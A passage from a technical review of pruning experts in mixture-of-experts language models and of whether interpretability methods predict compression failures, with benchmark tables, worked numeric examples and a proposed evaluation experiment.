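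The next block receives the stream only after normalization. Suppose the stream is (7, −1.2) before this layer and the original layer changes it to (10, 0). Without A it becomes (9, 0.8), and without B it becomes (12.25, −1.2). Deleting B moves the stream by 2.55, about twice the 1.28 from deleting A. But RMSNorm (leaving out its learned constants) turns the three vectors into (1.41, 0), (1.41, 0.13) and (1.41, −0.14), so the error in the next block's input is about the same in both cases. Normalization removes nearly all of the change along the stream's own direction. The remaining error can also change which experts later routers pick.

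The main methods for choosing which experts to delete measure different steps of this process.

### How often an expert runs, and how much it adds

Ranking experts by frequency, or how often the router picks them, counts every use equally. It therefore readily deletes an expert that runs rarely but contributes a lot when it does. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a score that avoids this:

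$$\text{REAP}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t=1}^{n_j} g_{j,t}\,\lVert E_{j,t}\rVert$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of tokens that use expert $j$, and $g_{j,t}$ and $E_{j,t}$ are the expert's share and output on the $t$-th of those tokens. The average covers only those tokens, so being rarely used doesn't lower an expert's score. On the single token above, A scores 3 and B scores 1.2, so REAP would delete B first.

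The evidence for REAP consists of scores. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 128 experts per layer, after the removal of half of them:

| Method | Coding (%) | Maths (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| Frequency | 45.2 | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| REAP | 54.1 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| Merging (HC-SMoE) | 36.4 | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| Merging (M-SMoE) | 39.7 | 83.1 | 45.1 |

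REAP has a large advantage over frequency-based pruning on coding and none on maths. When only a quarter of the experts were removed, the two methods also tied on coding. The choice of method can matter far more in larger models. With half of Kimi K2's experts removed, the coding average was 62.4% under REAP and 5.6% under frequency-based pruning, compared with 63.1% for the original model.

The last two rows of the table come from methods that average similar experts instead of deleting them. Lasby and colleagues argue that such merging has an unavoidable cost. Suppose the router mixes two experts 90–10 on one token and 10–90 on another. A merged expert with a fixed 50–50 mixture gets both tokens wrong. If $r$ is the first expert's part of the pair's combined share, the smallest possible error is roughly

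$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\big]\cdot \mathrm{Var}(r)\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert E_i-E_j\rVert^2$$

The merging error is zero only if the two experts are identical or the router always mixes them in the same proportion. The derivation treats the merged expert's output as a fixed mixture of the two original outputs, whereas real methods average the weights. Pruning also causes error whenever the deleted expert would have run, so the formula alone doesn't show that pruning is better than merging.

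Pruning mostly scores better than merging when the model has to write something. In *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of a company's production tasks, the pruning method REAP beat a closely matched merging method in 16 of 20 comparisons. The failures were mostly invalid JSON (a data format), broken layouts and answers that ran too long. HC-SMoE, a merging method, did best on multiple choice, but it works somewhat like pruning because it leaves many experts unmerged and merges the rest in a few clusters of dozens each.

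### Whether the remaining experts can compensate

The size of an expert's output doesn't determine how much its removal matters. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) proves this with two sets of three experts that have equal shares. The first set has outputs of 8, 3 and 10, which average 7. Deleting the 8 does the least harm, because the other two average 6.5. The second set has outputs of 8, 3 and −10, which average 0.33. Deleting the 8 moves that average to −3.5, and deleting the 3 does the least harm. Both sets have the same sizes and shares, so a method that uses only sizes and shares can't choose correctly in both.

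RAZOR therefore measures the change in the layer's output $y$. If expert $n$ takes the place of expert $i$, the size of the change is

$$\delta_i = \frac{\big\lVert g_i\,(E_i-y) - g_n\,(E_n-y)\big\rVert}{1-g_i+g_n}$$

where $g_n$ is the newcomer's router score on the same scale as the original shares (0.2 for C in the example). The harm is small if the deleted expert's output was close to the overall mixture, or if the newcomer deviates from the mixture in a similar way. In the example, $\delta$ is 1.28 for A and 2.55 for B. B has the smaller output, but no other expert supplies anything like it, while C can stand in for A.

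Song and Zheng compared the methods on nine tasks, including coding, competition maths and tool use. After the removal of half the experts, the averages were:

| Model | Original | Frequency | REAP | RAZOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 44.8 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.6 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 58.7 |

RAZOR also beat REAP on every task at both 25% and 50% removal, but this doesn't confirm the explanation behind RAZOR, because the two methods also average over tokens differently. When the researchers built the score up in stages, making it more exact didn't reliably help. Accounting for the rescaled shares brought GLM's predictions closer to the original model's but moved Qwen's further away, by 7% at 25% removal and 12% at 50%.

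One likely reason is that the formula is exact only for a single deletion. When half the experts are deleted, a deleted expert's replacement may be gone too. In the example, RAZOR rates A as the safer deletion because C can replace it, but if C is also deleted, D has to replace A.

### How much normalization absorbs

Li and Xu (2027), in *FN-Prune*, measure the change one step later. They subtract an expert's contribution from the stream $r$, apply the next normalization $\Phi$ to both versions, and average the squared difference over all calibration tokens:

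$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \Phi(r) - \Phi(r - g_i E_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Tokens that don't use the expert count as zero, so this score also reflects how often the expert runs. It keeps the original routing, without adding a replacement expert or rescaling the other experts' shares. In the example, subtracting A's contribution turns (10, 0) into (7, 0). The two vectors are identical after normalization, so FN-Prune would score deleting A as harmless.

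| Measurement on the example token | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| REAP: share times output size | 3 | 1.2 |
| RAZOR: change in the layer's output | 1.28 | 2.55 |
| FN-Prune: change after normalization (before squaring) | 0 | 0.17 |
| Actual change after rerouting and normalization | 0.13 | 0.14 |

REAP would delete B and the other two methods would delete A, although the actual changes are nearly equal. Real scores average over many thousands of tokens, which may reduce such disagreements but won't necessarily remove them.

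The cleanest test of FN-Prune removed the same number of experts from every layer and changed only how they were ranked. With half the experts removed, the perplexity of OLMoE, a small open model, rose from 15.41 to 32.48 under FN-Prune and to 49.14 when experts were ranked by frequency. With a quarter removed, FN-Prune beat frequency in only one of three models. These results show that FN-Prune's ranking is better than frequency when many experts are removed. The evidence that normalization is the reason is weaker, because in a comparison of 16 variants, an unnormalized score based on the size of each expert's contribution did better on one of the two models tested.

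Comparing results across papers is even harder. Li and Xu report that Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 21.9% of GSM8K's school maths problems after REAP removed half its experts, and 69.5% after FN-Prune did. Lasby and colleagues report 87.7% for REAP with the same model and level of removal, and 87.1% even for frequency. Lasby and colleagues calibrated on maths problems, whereas Li and Xu used Wikipedia text. The prompts differed too, so calibration may not account for the whole gap, but it probably matters more here than the choice of formula. Lasby and colleagues also found that calibrating on general web text made some pruned models fail every coding problem.

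### The few experts that every answer needs

The evidence that super experts matter is much more direct than the evidence for most experts, which is a somewhat better average score when a method keeps them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* traces massive activations, the extreme values that attention sinks depend on, to a handful of experts in the early layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest output values are 744, 540 and 430, and the next largest in the model is 63.5.

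The researchers deleted these experts and compared the result with random deletions:

| Model and deletion | Perplexity | Average task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 8.70 | 70.22 |
| 3 super experts deleted | 59.86 | 55.00 |
| Random experts deleted | 8.71 | 70.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 3.33 | 75.64 |
| 10 super experts deleted | 5.18 | 1.81 |
| Random experts deleted | 3.35 | 75.53 |

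The two models were evaluated on different tests, so their task scores aren't comparable. Deleting the three Qwen experts also eliminated the massive activations. The deletion experiment is an intervention with a suitable control, so it establishes that the models depend on these experts. DeepSeek-R1 lost almost all of its reasoning performance while its perplexity stayed low, which is an extreme case of perplexity failing to reflect damage.

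Super experts stay the same across different kinds of text and after a base model is trained into a chat model. Like super weights, they therefore seem to support every answer without explaining any particular one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that attention-sink tokens have especially high router scores for super experts, while other tokens spread their scores more evenly. This is a correlation, but it suggests that removing rarely used experts could be risky, because an expert that matters mainly for one or two tokens per text could easily have a low usage count.

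The loss of a super expert might explain an odd result in Li and Xu's preliminary tests. Removing 48 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, spread evenly over the layers, raised perplexity from 11.82 to 496.85. Removing the same number in a different distribution raised it only to 27.98. Li and Xu were testing how to distribute deletions and did not check whether the first set included a super expert.

### Reasoning that runs in circles

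Other failures have a clear cause but no known mechanism. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, used REAP to cut a 122-billion-weight reasoning model from 256 experts per layer to 64. The model was already quantized to 2 bits, and the experts that remained were identical, byte for byte, to those in the unpruned 2-bit version. Jha tested both on 120 coding problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer:

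| Version | Solved | Reached the limit | Of these, in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 experts per layer, 2 bits | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| 256 experts per layer, 2 bits | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| 256 experts per layer, 4 bits | 110 | 8 | 0 |

A loop means that the model repeats the same text word for word until it runs out of tokens. Since the first two versions differ only in the missing experts, 2-bit rounding alone doesn't cause the loops. But the experiment included no pruned version at 4 bits, so it can't rule out that the loops need both pruning and heavy rounding.

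Chance also plays a part. On 130 new problems, Jha stopped each answer once it began to loop and let the model try again, up to three times in all. This raised the number solved from 89 to 104. Discouraging the model from reusing tokens had already reduced the loops on the first 120 problems from 44 to 25. Removing the directions that four attention heads wrote most strongly during loops looked promising on the problems used to design the edit, but on other problems the model solved 68 with the edit and 74 without it.

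The best repair restored two experts per layer and added small trained corrections to the rest. With the same retries and the same penalty on repetition, it solved 116 of the 130 problems instead of 104. It removed only about 23% of the typical layer's error. It reduced ordinary wrong answers (from 16 to 8) as well as loops (from 9 to 4), so it seems to improve the model generally rather than fix a specific looping mechanism. Jha doesn't claim to know why it works, or whether the improvement comes from the restored experts or the corrections.

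Suppressing the repetition isn't enough. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tested a ban on repeating short stretches of text in pruned reasoning models that have no experts. In some settings the models finished more answers, but most of the additional ones were wrong. The ban also cut an unpruned model's coding score from 73.2% to 19.5%, because normal code contains repetition.

Milder pruning has a different effect. When Song and Zheng removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the share of coding answers that reached an 8,192-token limit rose from 16.0% to 24.2% with REAP and 25.8% with RAZOR. Fewer than 1% of these answers were highly repetitive. However, Song and Zheng had also switched off the model's long reasoning, so the milder pruning may not be the only reason for the difference.

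### The same score with different answers

In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) pruned a model with 512 experts per layer so that it could run on a small server. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The pruned model kept 384 experts per layer, selected by REAP on coding data. It got 87 of 246 attempts right, compared with 78 for the original, gaining 31 right answers and losing 22. A difference like this could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27).

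The 53 changes resemble the answer flips seen under quantization, but they don't all reflect damage or improvement. The attempts used random sampling, so even a tiny disturbance could lead to a different solution. The original model's score varied between 23 and 30 out of 82 across random seeds. To find out how many changes pruning caused, we would need to know how many answers change between two runs of the original.

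Cutting deeper had clearer effects. These are the results for three selections of 288 experts per layer:

- The REAP selection, again based on coding data, got 66 attempts right.
- The experts that ran most often on ARC training puzzles got only 58 right, although the data matched the task.
- The REAP selection with its least-used experts (about 16 per layer) exchanged for ones that ARC puzzles used more got 80 right.

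Frequency data was therefore useful for correcting another method's choice of experts, but not for choosing all of them. The frequency selection failed in the opposite way to Jha's model, by finishing its reasoning too early. It ended 85% of its attempts before the token limit, compared with 70% for the original. A test on fixed reasoning texts did little to reveal this problem. On that test, the frequency selection was much closer to the original than the 288-expert REAP selection was, yet it solved fewer puzzles.

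### Do experts hold separate abilities?

If each expert had its own subject or skill, removing it should take away that ability and little else. Nguyen and Trinh found some evidence of this. Their best 288-expert model solved puzzles about as well as the original, but 91 of the 248 programs it wrote on the smaller server didn't run, mostly because of indentation errors. They then restored eight experts per layer, mostly ones the router often used for program code. When both versions wrote programs to continue the same 165 pieces of reasoning, 37.6% failed to compile without the restored experts and 5.5% failed with them.

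The experts were chosen using a correlation with routing, but restoring them was an intervention, and it shows that they help the model write valid code. They may also do other things. The comparison didn't include a version with eight other experts restored, so some of the gain may come from having more experts.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to separate hazardous knowledge from general knowledge through training. They added eight new experts to every layer and trained the model so that text on a hazardous subject changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones. The router learned to send each kind of text to the matching group. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light unlearning step to the remaining model.

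To measure what the new experts held, they compared the final model with and without them. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, the scores were:

| Model | With the new experts (%) | Without them (%) | General knowledge, with and without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 and 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 82.4 and 81.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71.0 | 33.6 | 72.6 and 68.7 |

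All other weights are the same in both versions, so the new experts must account for the difference. A control on Intern-S2 before the unlearning step supports this. Deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

The control also shows that deletion alone wasn't enough. It left the score at 64.3%, with most of the knowledge still available, and the score fell to 29.6% only after the unlearning step. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts that all tokens share, such as attention.

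The removal held up better than ordinary unlearning when the researchers trained the models further on general instructions. The Qwen model without the new experts ended at 42.8%, while the best competing method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the researchers kept the new experts in place during this training and deleted them afterwards, along with whatever those experts had learned. The test therefore doesn't show how well the removal would hold up if someone further trained the released model, which lacks those experts.

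These results show that training can concentrate an ability in chosen experts, but not that experts divide up knowledge this way on their own. The researchers designed the method on the assumption that experts don't. Even the trained separation is imprecise. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the general-knowledge test but accounted for 57–75% of the points the three models lost on it compared with the originals.

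## Do internal explanations predict anything that more testing would not?

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* recommends evaluating compressed models with circuit analysis as well as accuracy and perplexity. But its most striking example, the pruned GPT-2 that preferred the wrong name, would also have failed an ordinary test of the name task. Internal explanations take a lot of work, so they are worth using for evaluation only if they do something that a few more tests can't.

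Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that internal explanations could help fix known problems, detect faulty reasoning behind good answers, and predict failures. For compression, this would mean predicting errors on untested inputs, showing which weights to protect, and distinguishing a real repair from one that only hides the damage.

### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

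Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing how a model solves a task helps predict when it will fail. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five tasks that included the name task. For each task, they took an algorithm proposed in earlier research and searched the residual stream for the part that holds the algorithm's key intermediate result. On the name task, that result is whether the answer is the first or second name.

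To check a new prompt, they copied only that part of its state into prompts the model had already solved:

$$r_{\text{patched}} = (I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{solved}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{new}}$$

The rows of $Q$ are the directions that hold the intermediate result. Suppose the model answers the new prompt with the first name. If its state clearly encodes "first", copying it into a solved prompt about Tom and Anna should produce "Tom", and copying it into other solved prompts should also produce the first name in each. If it doesn't, the model probably reached its answer in some other way, and the method predicts an error. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation.

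They compared it with the model's own confidence and with probes trained on the activations behind right and wrong answers. The score is the probability that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On familiar prompts, the simpler methods were often as good or better. The researchers then changed details of the prompts that shouldn't affect the answer. These are five of the ten changes, with the best of four confidence scores for each:

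| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price ranges, another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

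Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. The clearest evidence that the mechanism matters is that, on all six changes to the name, price and recall tasks, a probe trained where the intermediate result is stored did better than the same kind of probe trained on the last token of the prompt. For names in another language, the first probe scored 0.806 and the second 0.607.

The case against ordinary testing has two weaknesses. First, counterfactual simulation needs a separate run for every solved prompt, so with 20 of them it takes about 20 times as much compute as a confidence score. Asking the question 20 times in different words and checking whether the answers agree would take about as much compute, but the baselines did not include this. Second, on the name and price tasks, the algorithm also gives the correct answer, so anyone who knows the algorithm could check the model's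 answers with it. The result for factual recall is more useful because no such shortcut exists.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which rule a model had learned. They trained 270 tiny transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data were consistent with two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other also requiring proper nesting. The rules give different answers only on strings such as "))((", which were not in the training data.

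Some models had attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings, by separating the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened from the rest. Of the models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues compared this clue with simple attention statistics and with the training settings alone (depth, width and weight decay), using the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above:

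| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing how a model was trained gave better predictions than looking inside it, except when the training settings were new. For compression, the equivalent settings would be the method, the number of bits and the size of the model. I therefore expect internal measurements to be most useful for a compression method that nobody has tested.

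The heads that predicted rule-following did not always help models follow the rule. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in models with one type of nesting head, those models followed the nesting rule more often. Flattening lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Pruning heads because they look unnecessary on calibration data may therefore change how a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

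Neither experiment used compressed models, and the parentheses models had at most 153,000 weights. The closest evidence from compression comes from Chang and colleagues, who found that rounding does the most damage on documents with small residual streams in the original model. But they also found that different quantization methods mostly fail on the same documents. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* likewise reports that different ways of rounding activations lose correct answers on overlapping sets of questions. Testing one compressed copy is therefore an easy way to predict where another will fail, and an internal measurement would have to predict those failures better.

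A harder test is under way for uncompressed models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks competitors to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad maths problem will also solve altered versions of it. In early trials on a small sample, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. Both figures are uncertain by 7 to 10 points, so the ranking could change.

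### Guiding compression

Gupta and colleagues cite Task-Circuit Quantization as an example of how identifying the affected computations can guide compression. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, keep about 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits and round the rest with GPTQ. They choose the weights with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = |W|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right|\cdot|Q(W)-W|$$

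Here $Q(W)$ is the rounded weight, and the gradient measures how strongly the loss on sample text responds to the weight. Multiplying the gradient by the rounding error estimates the harm from rounding. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates the harm from deleting the weight, and including this second estimate keeps the score from depending too heavily on an estimated rounding error.

In the example from the first section, the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 had rounding errors of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. If the fourth input is 10 and the others are 1, the gradients are proportional to the inputs, and the scores are proportional to 0, 0.0031, 0.0024 and 0.016. The fourth weight has the highest score, and keeping only that weight precise gives an output of 0.90, compared with 0.91 originally and 0.50 with all four weights rounded.

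Xiao and colleagues compared the method with plain GPTQ and with SliM-LLM, which gives more bits to important groups of weights. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Version | School maths | MMLU | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.46 | 66.51 | 67.6 |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 2.86 | 26.76 | 0.15 |
| SliM-LLM, about 2.1 bits | 20.12 | 34.84 | 0 |
| Task-Circuit, about 2.1 bits | 36.11 | 49.19 | 21.92 |
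| GPTQ, 3 bits | 51.96 | 56.30 | 36.65 |
| SliM-LLM, about 3.1 bits | 66.24 | 61.95 | 58.32 |
| Task-Circuit, about 3.1 bits | 67.07 | 63.28 | 60.41 |

All three methods used examples of the task as calibration data, so the table shows the benefit of choosing weights well, not of having task information. Another experiment measured the two benefits separately. On the humanities part of MMLU at 2 bits, SliM-LLM scored 23.96% and Task-Circuit Quantization scored 31.16% when both were calibrated on Wikipedia text. Calibrating Task-Circuit Quantization on humanities questions instead raised its score to 47.98%. Of its 24-point lead over SliM-LLM calibrated on Wikipedia, about 17 points therefore came from the data and 7 from the method.

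The method doesn't require an understanding of the mechanism. Xiao and colleagues define a circuit as any set of weights associated with performance on a task, and they don't work out what those weights compute. Choosing weights by the gradient alone gave 42.70% on MMLU at 2 bits, and gradient times weight, a standard measure of sensitivity, gave 47.86%. The method's full formula raised this only slightly, to 49.19%. Although interpretability research inspired the formula, the gain comes from measuring sensitivity. The study didn't test a circuit that researchers understand, so we don't know whether one would be a better guide for choosing weights.

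Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey of interpretability methods that further progress will depend on improving models from the inside. They might be right about compression, partly because a sensitivity score reflects only the sample text. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves that rounding weights to fit the calibration data better can give worse results on a new input. For example, if the weights are 0.14 and 0.10 and the calibration inputs are always 1 and 0.5, the correct output is 0.19. With a rounding step of 0.1, rounding the weights to 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.20, closer than the 0.15 from rounding both to 0.1. But if the inputs are 0 and 1, the first choice is off by 0.1 and the second is exact. Someone who knew what the second weight was for might avoid this mistake, but so might someone with more varied calibration data.

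### A repair or a disguise?

A compressed model can regain its score without regaining the computation it lost. The refusal repair and the second step of the 4-bit repair may both have done this. Applying each repair to the original model would be a good check, and it requires no explanation of what happens inside. Output tests can also distinguish between some internal explanations, as when Wen and colleagues tested whether pruning had erased answers or only ranked them lower.

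Other differences don't show in the output. Gupta and colleagues could measure how much damaged heads reduced the logits separately from how much the rest of the network restored them, although the two effects cancel in the final score. But nobody has shown that, among compressed models with the same score, those that rely heavily on this compensation fail more often on new tasks.

Researchers also need output tests to settle what an internal explanation means. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only a sentence that separates the two would show which. But looking inside the model can help researchers think of such tests. After finding the name circuit in GPT-2, for instance, researchers thought to try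 repeating the right name, which did confuse the model. Finding tests that nobody would otherwise have run is probably the most convincing use of internal explanations so far.

### How far can the explanations be trusted?

That same circuit kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference in its discoverers' test, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that other reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score depended on whether they replaced whole heads or single connections between heads, what they replaced them with, and at which tokens they did so.

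The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that works on average may not predict individual failures well.

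Replacing a head's output with zero removes everything it supplies, including information that is the same for every prompt, such as that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average keeps that shared information. The two tests therefore measure different things, and researchers need to say which one they are using. Miller and colleagues don't conclude that circuits are meaningless. In two tiny transformers built from known programs, three automatic methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of replacement to define it.

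Replacing a head's output with zeros may push a model into states that never occur in normal use. This risk matters less for pruning, because a pruned model does receive zeros where the head used to be. For quantization, researchers can use the head's actual rounded output as the replacement.

Patching has a different weakness in badly damaged models. When Zhou and colleagues copied a clean state into a 2-bit model, the model didn't recover the answer. This could mean that the state was unimportant or that the later layers could no longer use it. Copying the damaged state into the original model avoids this ambiguity, because the original's later layers still work. Restoring several layers at once can also help.

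It is also unclear what researchers should measure. Lee and colleagues point out that changing a proposed feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. They cite a refusal feature, found in chats with an SAE, that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Single neurons would be simpler to compare because rounding weights or removing individual ones leaves every neuron in place. Researchers could follow the same neuron before and after compression without training an SAE. But a change in a neuron is hard to interpret if the neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and researchers would still have to show that such changes predict wrong answers.

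Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None met all three standards. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

### An experiment that could decide it

A fair test would show whether internal measurements help predict which answers a compressed model will get wrong better than output tests that use the same amount of compute. It would need several model families and many compression methods, including rounding, pruning and expert removal. The researchers would publish their choice of internal measurements, layers and type of ablation before seeing any failures.

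They would then fit the predictors on some methods and test them on others, as Li and colleagues did with training settings. Otherwise a predictor could succeed just by learning that 2-bit models are bad. Comparing compressed copies with similar average scores would also help, because the predictor would have to identify which questions each copy gets wrong, not just how many.

The most important choice is which behavioural predictor to compare the internal method with. A good one would combine the original model's lead over its second choice, the compressed model's confidence, how consistently the compressed model answers reworded versions of the question, and the failures of another compressed copy. If the internal method uses 20 runs per question, the behavioural predictor should get 20 as well. The comparison should also count the work of finding the mechanism, although researchers could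 spread that work over many questions and models.

The most informative test would compare the behavioural predictor alone with the same predictor plus the internal measurements. As a control, the researchers could instead add measurements from randomly chosen heads or directions. If only the original measurements improve predictions for unfamiliar compression methods, they contain information that the output tests did not provide.

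A second stage could test guidance and repair. The researchers would restore the components that the explanation identifies as responsible in one compressed copy, and the same number of weights, chosen by a sensitivity score, in another. They would then compare the two copies on tasks that weren't used to choose what to restore. The format of the olympiad challenge would suit the first stage well, with compressed copies of a model replacing the altered problems.
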